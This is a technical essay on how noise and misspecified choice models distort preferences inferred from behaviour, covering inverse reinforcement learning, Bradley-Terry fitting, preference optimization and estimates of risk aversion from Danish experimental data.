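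This model meets the weaker standard when it is correct, provided the chooser takes every optimal action at least sometimes. But each pattern of optimal actions then corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent rewards, so if the true model produces a different pattern from the expected one, the researcher infers a reward from the wrong class. This happens with the fifteen choices of the kayak and five of the horse, which this model can explain only by equal utilities. The logit model allows some error because many different choice rates imply the same best option.

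### Errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), explains this with a chooser who can go straight to a goal or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so the chooser behaves exactly as before. With a factor of 0.89, it counts as 89, and stopping becomes 1 unit more attractive. If we use 90,000 and 100,000 instead, stopping becomes 1,000 units more attractive. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour at 0.9 can therefore lead to different routes at 0.89, and the same construction works however close the two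 factors are.

Wrong beliefs about the dynamics cause a similar problem. Another example in the same paper describes a chooser on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right ends one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each result averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Nobody can distinguish these rewards by watching the chooser on the slippery grid, but on a grid without slipping the first favours moving right and the second penalises it.

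These results matter more for robots and human demonstrators than for forced-choice questions, because a single choice between two certain outcomes has no later steps to discount and no dynamics to get wrong. The results also matter when researchers infer a language model's values from long tasks in which it acts as an agent.

### Small mistakes and large reward errors

Equivalence is a blunt test because it treats a slightly wrong reward and a completely wrong one alike. The 2024 paper replaces it with a distance. The Euclidean distance between two rewards would be misleading, since doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC instead. It first removes the effects of potential shaping and redistribution by taking the smallest reward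 that differs from the original only in those ways, then rescales the result to length 1. If $s(R)$ is the standardised reward,

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert_2$$

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards, whose standardised versions are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. In the example with trembles, the fitted utilities are about 0.15 from the true ones. If a policy is chosen using one reward, its loss under the other, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

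By this measure, a wrong temperature causes no error in the inferred reward. But in any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Any error in the dynamics can do the same. Small errors in the policy can cause even larger errors in the inferred reward. In any behavioural model where small changes in reward cause only small changes in the policy, such as the Boltzmann model, some rewards that are almost as far apart as possible produce almost identical policies.

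An example with two options shows the idea of the proof. Under a logit rule with $\beta=1$, a chooser with utilities of 100.01 and 100 picks the first option 50.25% of the time. If we swap the utilities, it picks that option 49.75% of the time. Opposite preferences therefore produce policies that differ by only half a percentage point. Setting a minimum size for rewards does not prevent this, because the utilities are already large and only the difference between the two options is small.

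Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification, but their theorems show only that accuracy can't be guaranteed across all possible rewards. A single pair of rewards is enough to break such a guarantee, and the pairs in the proofs either leave the agent nearly indifferent or contain huge rewards that cancel out. Distinguishing a choice rate of 50.25% from an even split would take about 150,000 answers, so researchers shouldn't infer a preference from that rate anyway. The paper notes that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problems. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Simulations in which the true reward is known could measure how large the errors typically are.

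### How a wrong temperature can still do harm

The temperature result assumes that data is unlimited, that any reward can be inferred, and that only the inferred reward's ranking of policies matters. If any of these assumptions fails, a wrong temperature can change the conclusion.

Trade-offs against other quantities are the simplest case. Suppose a chooser picks the kayak over the horse 75% of the time and its true $\beta$ is 1, so the utility gap is 1.10. A researcher who assumes $\beta=2$ infers a gap of 0.55. The kayak ranks first with either gap. Now suppose delivering the kayak costs 1 unit more than delivering the horse, on the same scale. The kayak is worth the extra cost by 0.10 with the correct gap, but falls short by 0.45 with the wrong one.

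Developers make a trade-off of this kind when they train a language model on human preferences, because they usually penalise it for moving too far from a reference model. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the scale of the reward then determines how far the trained model moves. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 1. A reward gap of 1.10 raises the probability of the better response to 75%, and a gap of 2.20 raises it to 90%.

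Prior beliefs about the reward also have a scale. A researcher might expect the horse to be worth 1 unit more than the kayak, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then see the kayak chosen fifteen times in twenty. If the researcher assumes $\beta=1$, the most probable gap favours the kayak by 0.11. If the researcher assumes $\beta=0.5$, the answers carry less weight because they are treated as noisier, and the most probable gap favours the horse by 0.29. More answers at the same rate would eventually outweigh the prior under either assumption.

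Restricting the class of rewards can reverse an inferred preference even with unlimited data. Suppose a researcher correctly fixes the value of a dollar at 1 unit and wants to know how much more a kayak is worth than a horse. The chooser takes the kayak 40% of the time when it costs a dollar more than the horse. With the true $\beta$ of 1, the utility gap is −0.41, so the kayak is worth 0.59 more than the horse. With an assumed $\beta$ of 0.25, the gap is −1.62, and the kayak seems to be worth 0.62 less. With either $\beta$, the researcher correctly concludes that the chooser prefers the horse when the kayak costs a dollar more, but the wrong $\beta$ gives the wrong preference at equal prices. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the choices the researcher observed. If the researcher also offered the two at equal prices, the chooser would take the kayak 64% of the time,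 and no value of the kayak would fit both percentages with $\beta=0.25$.

Pooling raters who differ in noisiness can produce the wrong ranking for the group. Suppose one rater values response A above B by 1 unit and has a $\beta$ of 3, while another values B above A by 2 units and has a $\beta$ of 0.5. The first picks A 95% of the time and the second 27%, so A wins 61% of the pooled comparisons. But if their utilities are on a common scale, B has the higher average utility. Fitting a single temperature gives careful raters more influence than careless ones, however strong their preferences are. If the raters had the same utilities and differed only in $\beta$, the pooled ranking of A and B would be correct, because every rater with a positive $\beta$ picks the better option more than half the time.

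### Behaviour alone does not separate a planner from its reward

All of these theorems assume a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this model cannot be learned from the same behaviour as the reward without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For example, a perfectly rational planner can have a reward that favours exactly the actions we observe. A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always minimises its reward, can have the negative of that reward. A third planner can ignore its reward and carry out the observed policy.

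A smaller version of the problem occurs within the logit model. Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the utilities leaves every choice rate the same, so the fifteen kayak choices and five horse choices also fit a chooser who prefers the horse but tends to pick what it likes less. The robustness theorem for temperature excludes this case by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

Occam's razor gives us no good reason to reject the three strange pairs as needlessly complicated. We can measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair of planner and reward that reproduces a policy must be at least about as complex as the policy, because running the planner on the reward generates the policy. Each of the three pairs can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are all within a fixed number of lines of the simplest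 possible explanation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the result as showing that joint learning with a bias towards simplicity always admits degenerate solutions.

The argument shows that an observer can infer values from behaviour only by bringing in assumptions about the planner or using other data. One approach is to use what psychologists know about people to build better models of the planner. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues on choosers who discount the future hyperbolically, and an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that less misspecified models gave smaller reward errors. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into considerable practical difficulties. Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that watching the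 same chooser in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward, but they assumed that the planner maximises causal entropy.

A researcher can also estimate the noise from questions where the chooser's preference seems obvious, as in the earlier test for trembles, which asks whether to save 1,000 lives or one. This works only if the chooser prefers to save more people and is about as noisy on easy questions as on hard ones. The first assumption seems safe to me for most language models on common-sense grounds, but it is still an assumption about values that the choices alone can't confirm.

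### What Bradley-Terry fitting recovers when the model is false

The Bradley-Terry model implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, and real choosers may violate this. Software will still return a score for every option. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what these scores are in the limit of unlimited data. If $p_{ij}$ is the true rate of choosing $i$ over $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, the fit minimises

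$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the predicted rate matches the true one. The proof splits the average loss on each pair into an unavoidable part, due to the randomness of the answers, and this divergence. Only the divergence depends on the scores.

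The weights matter because a false model cannot fit every pair, so it fits the most frequently compared pairs best. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C and A over C 75% of the time each. Bradley-Terry would require 90% for the last pair. The fitted gaps then depend on which questions the researcher asks most:

| Comparisons | Gap between A and B | Gap between A and C | Predicted rate of A over C |
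|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.76 | 1.51 | 82% |
| A and C ten times as often as each other pair | 0.58 | 1.16 | 76% |
| A and C a tenth as often as each other pair | 1.03 | 2.05 | 89% |

Even the ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three options get the same score when every pair is compared equally often. Tripling the comparisons of A and B produces the ranking A, C, B, while tripling those of B and C produces B, A, C. This can also happen with a misspecified probit model, so it is a concern for procedures like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which choose the next pairs partly based on earlier answers.

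A good Bradley-Terry fit does not prove that the scores are anyone's utilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two different sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the winning source's probability of producing it to the losing source's. A developer could get such data without anyone comparing responses, by labeling every output of a strong model as the winner and every output of a weak model as the loser.

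Scores can be defined directly from the choice rates, which avoids the link function. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards that rank language models by human votes. Its scores include the Borda score, which is an option's average win rate against all the others, and rank centrality, which is the share of time a random walk spends at an option when the walk tends to move towards preferred options. In the 75% example, the Borda scores of A, B and C are 75%, 50% and 25%, however often each pair is compared. But a Borda score depends on which other options are on the list, and equal differences in average win rate need not be equal differences in value.

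### Learning a policy with the link left unknown

Kallus keeps the idea of an underlying reward but drops the assumption about the link. In this model people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability $\Phi(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\Phi$ is an unknown curve that never falls as the reward gap grows. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

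$$r(x,y)=\lambda\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

for some positive number $\lambda$ and some function $c$ of the prompt. When we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, $c(x)$ cancels. The number $\lambda$ only stretches the horizontal axis of the link, and since the link is unknown anyway, it can absorb the stretch. The choice rate is therefore an unknown increasing function of a quantity that we can compute from the policy. Kallus fits the policy and this function together, and proves that the result approaches the best policy as data accumulate.

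More than a ranking can be recovered even when the link can be any strictly increasing function, because utility gaps add up. If A beats B at the same rate that B beats C, the two gaps are equal under any such link, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. The rate of choosing A over C then shows how the link responds to a doubled gap. With enough different responses, the only change to the gaps that preserves all such sums is multiplying them by a constant.

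The method avoids the temperature problem by having the developer fix the distance from the reference policy directly, but it does not recover the scale of the reward. Without the scale, we cannot tell whether an improvement is worth a given loss in other units. As with a logit fit, we also cannot compare the strength of preferences between groups fitted separately. The missing scale does not affect exchange rates.

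The proof also assumes that the policies considered include the best one and that the responses are varied enough for the argument about sums to work. Either assumption may fail in practice. If the best policy is missing, each of Kallus's fitting methods may approach a different policy, and none of these is guaranteed to be close to the best one. The guarantees also apply to procedures that find the exact optimum, whereas training a neural network only approximates it.

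The most restrictive condition for studies of values is that every question must have the same link. Raters who have the same reward but differ in noisiness satisfy it if the developer assigns them to questions at random, because the average of their links is also an increasing curve. Raters with conflicting rewards generally do not satisfy it, and neither does a chooser who answers hard ethical questions more randomly than easy ones. Kallus shows that if the noise can vary freely with the question, and we know only that the better option is chosen at least half the time, we can generally learn from the data which of two responses has the higher reward, but not by how much.

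## How additive error models misread attitudes to risk and delay

Noise can distort an estimate even when the researcher has the right link function, because the sizes of the utility gaps may depend on the very attitude being measured. Economists met this problem when they estimated risk aversion. They often give a person the utility function

$$u_\omega(m)=\frac{m^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega}$$

for an amount of money $m$, or $\ln m$ when $\omega=1$. The number $\omega$ is the person's risk aversion. At 0 only the average payoff matters, and the higher $\omega$ is, the smaller the sure payment that the person would accept instead of a gamble.

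### Why a more cautious chooser seems to gamble more

Take the earlier choice between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a probability of 10% and 1 dollar otherwise. The gamble's advantage in expected utility is

$$D(\omega)=0.9\,u_\omega(1)+0.1\,u_\omega(60)-u_\omega(5)$$

and an additive-error model with a logistic link and $\beta=1$ turns this gap into a choice rate. The last column of the table gives the rates under a random parameter model with a precision of 2.5.

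| Risk aversion | Utility gap | Gambling rate, additive errors | Gambling rate, random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.185 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | under 0.01% |

The additive model predicts that people gamble less often as their risk aversion rises, but only up to a risk aversion of about 0.75. Above that, it predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often. In the model, a person with a risk aversion of 5 takes the gamble twice as often as a person at 0.75, even though the more risk-averse person would swap it for a sure $1.03 and the other would want $1.93.

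This happens because the utilities get closer together as risk aversion grows. Going from 1 dollar to 60 dollars adds 59 units of utility when $\omega$ is 0, but only 0.25 when $\omega$ is 5. The noise has the same spread in both cases, so at high risk aversion it swamps even a very firm preference.

### Why another link function does not help

In any additive-error model the gambling rate is $F(D(\omega))$, where the link $F$ increases with the gap $D$. The rate therefore falls with risk aversion only where $D$ falls. In the example, $D$ is negative for everyone above the point of indifference, but it approaches zero as $\omega$ grows because the utility of every amount of a dollar or more approaches zero. This means $D$ must rise at some point, and the gambling rate rises with it. The same argument holds for any increasing $F$, so a probit model has the same turning point of 0.75. Trembles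 pull all the rates towards 50% but don't move the turning point.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. Their proof covers the utility function above and the other common one, which defines risk aversion over absolute amounts instead of proportions.

Other utility functions do not avoid the problem as long as people maximise expected utility. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, show that for any two such people, one more risk averse than the other, there is a choice between a gamble and a sure payment in which the more risk-averse person gambles more often. This happens whenever the more risk-averse person's utility minus the other's, averaged over the gamble's outcomes, exceeds the same difference at the sure payment.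 Unless the difference is the same at every outcome, it is below average for at least one outcome, and a sure payment close to that outcome produces the anomaly. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't help, because the argument also applies to the rescaled utilities.

### Two answers for one choice rate, and a ceiling

If a person takes the gamble a third of the time and we assume $\beta=1$, risk aversions of 0.32 and 2 fit equally well. But someone with a risk aversion of 0.32 would swap the gamble for as little as $3.89, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 would accept as little as $1.11.

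The model also caps the estimate of risk aversion. With $\beta=1$, it cannot produce a gambling rate below 22%, so the best-fitting estimate for someone who gambles only 5% of the time is 0.75, however risk averse that person really is.

Larger payoffs lower the ceiling towards the point of indifference, and so does a change of units. If we write the same amounts in cents, the turning point falls from 0.75 to about 0.34, although nobody's preferences have changed. This suggests that the turning point reflects how we write the utilities down rather than anything about the person.

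### Estimates from 253 Danish adults

Apesteguia and Ballester tested how much this matters on data from Andersen and colleagues (2008), who had offered 253 Danish adults choices between pairs of gambles. In a typical pair, one gamble paid 4,500 or 50 kroner and the other paid 2,500 or 1,000 with the same probabilities. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted one level of risk aversion to all 7,928 choices, first with additive logit errors and then with a random parameter, and included trembles in both. They also ranked people by how often they chose the riskier gamble, and repeated the fits for the most cautious groups. The estimates in their 2015 working paper were:

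| Group | Additive errors | Random parameter | Additive errors, noise fixed | Random parameter, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 | 0.71 | 1.92 |

In the two columns headed "noise fixed", the size of the noise stays at its estimate for the whole sample. In the other two columns, each group has its own noise size.

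The additive model's estimates of risk aversion are lower throughout, especially in the cautious groups, and the differences are statistically significant. For 22 of the 36 pairs in which the answer depends on risk aversion, the additive model's turning point is below 0.66, its own estimate of risk aversion for the whole sample, so the problem isn't limited to people who are extremely risk-averse.

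When each group has its own noise level, the additive model's $\beta$ rises from 0.28 for everyone to 129 for the most cautious fifth, which offsets the shrinking utility gaps. The random parameter model's precision rises only from 2.5 to 2.7. If $\beta$ must be the same for every group, the additive model hardly distinguishes the cautious fifth from everyone else.

### Does a lower estimate mean a biased one?

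In *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Conte and Hey (2018) replied to Apesteguia and Ballester's 2018 journal article and used its whole-sample estimates of 0.66 and 0.75. They object that nobody knows the true risk aversion of the Danish sample, so a lower estimate need not be biased. $\omega$ also has a different meaning in each model, since it is a fixed trait in one and the centre of a distribution in the other. And no single pair of gambles could identify both $\omega$ and the size of the noise. But with all the Danish choices, they find that the likelihood of the additive model has a single peak, so the data identify one best estimate.

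They then simulated 1,000 data sets from each fitted model, using the same gambles, and fitted both models to each:

| Model that produced the choices | True risk aversion | Additive estimate | Random parameter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive errors | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random parameter | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Each model recovers the true value only from data that it generated itself. Conte and Hey's conclusion that the additive model is safe to use seems too strong, because in their simulations it is safe only when it is the true model. The two estimates differ by 0.09 in the real data. In the simulations, they differ by 0.08 when the random parameter model is true and by 0.04 when the additive model is true, so the real difference is closer to what the random parameter model produces. This is weak evidence for that model, though, since everyone in the simulations has the same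 $\omega$ (or the same distribution of it) and real people do not.

In their more recent paper, *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) narrow down when the problem matters. According to them, multiplying all utility gaps by the same factor does not distort the estimate of risk aversion if the researcher estimates $\beta$ along with it, because $\beta$ absorbs the factor. For example, changing dollars to cents multiplies every gap by $100^{1-\omega}$, which is constant for any one chooser. Distortions can arise when the researcher imposes one error scale on sets of tasks whose utilities are on different scales. Letting the noise differ between the sets makes the estimates stable again.

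A shared $\beta$ also fails for people who differ in risk aversion, because the factor $100^{1-\omega}$ differs from person to person and no single $\beta$ can offset it for everyone. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, confirmed this by estimating the risk aversion of each of the 253 Danes. When they gave each person a separate noise level, the additive model mostly agreed with the random parameter model and three other models. When everyone shared one noise level, the additive model compressed all the estimates to between −1 and 1 and moved 164 of them by more than 0.2. In each of the other four models, at least 199 people's estimates stayed within 0.2 of their earlier values.

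The additive model is most misleading when a researcher compares choosers and assumes they are all equally noisy. Someone who compared the risk attitudes of several language models this way could conclude that those attitudes are much more alike than they really are.

### Why delay is less affected

Impatience causes the same problem when all the payments lie in the future. Suppose a person chooses between 5,000 dollars in five years and 6,000 dollars in ten, and values a payment $t$ years away at its amount divided by $(1+\omega)^t$, where $\omega$ is now the discount rate. The person is indifferent at a rate of about 4%. Above 19%, an additive-error model predicts that a more impatient person is more likely to wait, because heavy discounting shrinks the values of both payments and the gap between them. If the earlier payment were immediate, discounting would shrink only the value of the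 later one, and greater impatience would always make waiting less likely.

The Danish participants also chose between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum up to two years after that. The discount rate would have to exceed 425% a year before the problem appeared in any of these choices, so the two models gave almost the same estimates: 27.4% with additive errors and 26.5% with a random parameter. The difference was not statistically significant. This agreement depends on the earlier payment being only a month away. If it were five years away, with the same sums and two-year gap, the turning point would fall to 24%, below both estimates.

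### Moving the noise or rescaling the gaps

A random parameter model avoids the problem because it doesn't use the size of a utility gap. Raising the typical level of risk aversion raises every draw by the same amount, so some draws that favored the gamble now favor the sure payment, and none change in the other direction.

Such a model needs trembles, which are random reversals of a person's intended choice, to allow for plainly worse choices. Four of the questions in the Danish data offered a choice between two sure amounts, such as 3,850 kroner and 2,000 kroner. Without trembles, the whole data set would be impossible under the model if even one person took the 2,000. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore included trembles, and estimated that they happened 5% of the time.

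Conte and Hey point out that random parameter models are also harder to fit when several parameters vary. Instead of finding the single parameter value at which a person is indifferent, the researcher has to find a surface of such values and work out how often a random draw falls on each side of that surface. Wilcox notes in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* that simple versions of these models do not extend conveniently from gambles over one set of outcomes to gambles over another.

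Wilcox later proposed a different repair, called contextual utility. It keeps the additive errors but divides each utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. In the 60-dollar example, the gap becomes

$$\frac{D(\omega)}{u_\omega(60)-u_\omega(1)}=0.1-\frac{u_\omega(5)-u_\omega(1)}{u_\omega(60)-u_\omega(1)}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the increase in utility from 1 dollar to 60 that comes from the first 4 dollars. As risk aversion increases from 0, this fraction rises steadily from 0.07 towards 1, so the gap falls steadily from 0.03 towards −0.9 and the anomaly disappears. The units also cancel, so it no longer matters whether we count in dollars or cents.

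Wilcox proved that, under contextual utility, more risk-averse people choose the riskier of two gambles less often when both gambles have the same three possible outcomes and the riskier one is a more spread-out version of the other with the same average. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this can fail with more outcomes. In their example, one gamble pays 50 with 90% probability, and 0 or 100 with 5% probability each. The riskier one pays 10 or 90 with 40% probability each, and 0 or 100 with 10% probability each. Under contextual utility, a person with a risk aversion of 0.9 chooses the riskier gamble more often than one with a risk aversion of 0.7.

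Another repair replaces each option's expected utility with its certainty equivalent, the sure payment the person would find equally good. This works whenever one of the options is a sure payment. It can fail when both are gambles, and with the utility function used here it fails for all 36 Danish pairs in which the answer depends on risk aversion. Researchers can also score each gamble by its average payoff minus $\omega$ times its variance. Each extra unit of $\omega$ then changes the gap between two gambles' scores by the same amount, so the gap never reverses direction as $\omega$ rises.

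### When greater risk aversion should mean less gambling

Keffert and Schweizer accept the criticism of the standard additive model but think that Apesteguia and Ballester ask too much of its replacements. A person who becomes more risk averse does not necessarily prefer the safer option more strongly. Suppose one gamble pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal probability, and a safer one pays 4 with probability one third and 10 otherwise. People with a risk aversion above 4.91 prefer the safer gamble. But someone who is extremely risk averse cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is 4 in both, so they are nearly indifferent. If people make more mistakes when they care less about the choice, the rate of choosing the riskier gamble should indeed climb back towards 50% as risk aversion becomes extreme.

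Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by how much money would have to be added to every outcome of the worse option to make it as good as the better one. In the example with 4, 9 and 12, this premium peaks at a risk aversion of 6 and then declines. In the 60-dollar example it never declines. A person with a risk aversion of 0.75 would need an extra $2.31 to accept the gamble, and a person at 2 would need $3.54, even though the utility gap between the options shrinks from 1.27 to 0.70. Keffert and Schweizer require a model to predict less gambling at higher risk aversion only for pairs where the premium keeps rising. They prove that the premium keeps rising whenever one option is a sure payment, and for pairs like the Danish ones, so the original objection to the standard additive model still holds.

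Contextual utility fails even this weaker test. In Keffert and Schweizer's counterexample, one gamble pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal probability and the other pays 4 or 7. But the failure is slight. The rescaled gap in favour of the safer gamble peaks at 0.27 when risk aversion is about 5.5, then falls towards 0.25. Contextual utility never fails this way in the Danish questions.

Their own model adds the noise to the premium, so people make errors in money rather than in utility. It passes the weaker test by construction, allows people to occasionally choose a plainly worse option, and is about as easy to fit as the standard model. None of the five models they compared clearly fits the Danish choices best.

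The choice between a random parameter model and Keffert and Schweizer's model depends on whether people make more mistakes when little is at stake. In their example, two gambles have the same worst outcome, and everyone with a risk aversion above 1.20 prefers the safer one. If the safer gamble's worst outcome is just 0.01 lower, everyone above 10.16 prefers the other gamble. A random parameter model then predicts that extremely risk-averse people will switch from almost always choosing the safer gamble to almost never choosing it. If errors are in money, these people choose each gamble about half the time, with or without the reduction.

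## Simulations in which the true values are known

Researchers can't tell which of two competing estimates is wrong from choices like those of the 253 Danes, because they don't know the true values. In a simulation, they set the true values themselves. They generate choices from those values and a chosen noise process, fit a model that assumes a different noise process, and measure how far the fitted values are from the true ones. Most studies also fit the correct model, because any estimate from a limited number of choices will be slightly off. If the correct model comes close to the true values and the other doesn't, the wrong noise assumption caused the error.

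Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people instead of recruiting them because checking an inferred reward requires knowing what the person wants, and finding that out from real people already requires assumptions about how they make mistakes. Economists had the same difficulty. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, discuss two papers that tried to find the best theory of decisions under risk, and both had to assume a noise process.

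A simulation can show the size and direction of an error, but only for the values, noise and questions that the researcher put in. It can't show which noise process real choosers follow.

### Two kinds of noise at once

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) simulates choosers with two kinds of noise. Preference noise changes the chooser's attitude to risk from trial to trial, as in a random parameter model. Response noise then acts on the difference in utility between the options, as in an additive-error model with a logistic link.

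In their main example, the chooser values $x$ dollars at $x^\alpha$, so an exponent $\alpha$ below 1 means risk aversion. The exponent varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 and averages 0.9, which is mildly risk averse. The choice is between 5 dollars for sure and a fair gamble, a 50% chance of 10 dollars. The gamble's advantage is $0.5\cdot 10^\alpha-5^\alpha$, which gives these rates:

| Exponent on the trial | Utility gap in favour of the gamble | Gambling rate |
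|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.65 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 0.90 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.15 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 1.40 | 3.04 | 95% |

The chooser prefers the sure payment on 60% of trials, so with preference noise alone it would gamble 40% of the time. With response noise alone (the exponent fixed at 0.9), it would gamble 43% of the time. With both, Bhatia and Loomes report that it gambles 53% of the time, though their formula gives closer to 52%. When the chooser is risk averse, the gap in utility between the options is never larger than 0.66, so response noise often overturns its preference. When it is risk seeking, the gap can be more than four times as large, and response noise rarely matters.

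Taking the majority answer as the preference gives the wrong result here for every average exponent between 0.87 and 1, even though this method usually assumes little and both kinds of noise are symmetric around zero. The size of the effect depends on how we write the utilities. If we divide each utility by its exponent, as the standard formula for risk aversion does, the same chooser gambles only 47% of the time, but a chooser with an average exponent of 0.97 still gambles more than half the time.

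### Distorted probabilities that nobody has

Preference noise can also affect how a chooser weighs probabilities. According to cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Bhatia and Loomes give a probability $p$ the weight $e^{-(-\ln p)^\gamma}$. When $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and when $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight.

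Suppose $\gamma$ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, utility is simply money, and the choice is between a 1% chance of $10 and 10 cents for sure. At $\gamma=0.5$, the 1% chance is weighted as almost 12%, so the gamble is worth $1.07 more than the sure payment. At $\gamma=1.5$, the chance is weighted as practically zero, but the gamble is still worth only about 10 cents less than the sure payment. With logistic response noise, the chooser gambles 74% of the time at $\gamma=0.5$ and 48% of the time at $\gamma=1.5$, and so mostly gambles overall. If the choice is instead between a 99% chance of $10 and $9.90 for sure, the larger gap favors the sure payment, and the chooser mostly takes it.

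A chooser who weighs probabilities correctly on average therefore seems to like long shots and dislike near-certain gambles, the pattern that prospect theory explains with distorted weights. The pattern persists for average values of $\gamma$ up to 1.15, where the chooser underweights small probabilities on average. The same noise can make this chooser usually choose 8 dollars for sure over an 80% chance of 10 dollars, but a 20% chance of 10 dollars over a 25% chance of 8 dollars. Someone who maximises expected utility without noise would never switch like this, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

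### What a fit recovers

Researchers usually fit a model to many choices instead of counting majorities, so Bhatia and Loomes also simulated choices between pairs of gambles from an earlier study and fitted a model with response noise only. When the choosers also had preference noise, the fitted exponents were too high for very risk-averse choosers and too low for the others. Choosers with average exponents of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, who are risk neutral or risk seeking, all appeared risk averse. The fitted $\gamma$ was too low at every true value, so choosers with undistorted weights seemed to exaggerate small probabilities. Fits that included both kinds of noise came close to the true values.

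The direction of this error depends on the questions, so no simple correction will remove it. A chooser with an average exponent of 1 looks risk seeking in the choice between 5 dollars and the fair gamble, because it gambles more than half the time. The same chooser looks risk averse in the fits to many pairs of gambles.

Comparisons between choosers can also be wrong. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who takes the fair gamble 53% of the time and a woman who takes it 47% of the time. If he has preference noise and she doesn't, he is the more risk averse of the two, because his average exponent is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95. Someone who looked only at how often they gamble would conclude the opposite. The same mistake is possible with language models, for example if one of them reasons before answering and arrives at different priorities each time.

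In the last example, a chooser discounts delayed money by a daily factor that varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1. It takes 5 dollars now over 10 dollars in a week 79% of the time, but takes 5 dollars in three months over 10 dollars a week later only 48% of the time. Psychologists often explain such a switch by a special preference for the present, which this chooser doesn't have. Most of the drop doesn't require preference noise either. With the factor fixed at 0.75, the rates would be about 98% and 50%, because after three months both sums are worth almost nothing to the chooser and response noise makes the choice nearly random. Preference noise is needed only to push the second rate below half.

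Bhatia and Loomes call much of this an existence proof, and they don't claim that noise explains the differences between groups in published studies. They chose how widely the exponent varies, and a smaller spread would produce smaller errors. They recommend fitting a distribution of preferences instead of a single value, but concede that nobody can yet identify the right noise process from the choices alone. Their simulations also draw a new attitude on each trial, whereas real preferences may drift, so that a person's attitudes on one trial resemble those on the trial before.

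### Choices that divide a sum

Some economists ask people to divide a sum of money among several possible events instead of choosing between two gambles, because each answer seems to carry more information. In *Error Stories and the Estimation of Preference Functionals Using 3-way Allocation Data*, Dong, Georgalos and Hey simulated what happens when the researcher assumes the wrong noise process for divisions among three events. They note that choosing a noise process is more complicated with three events than with two.

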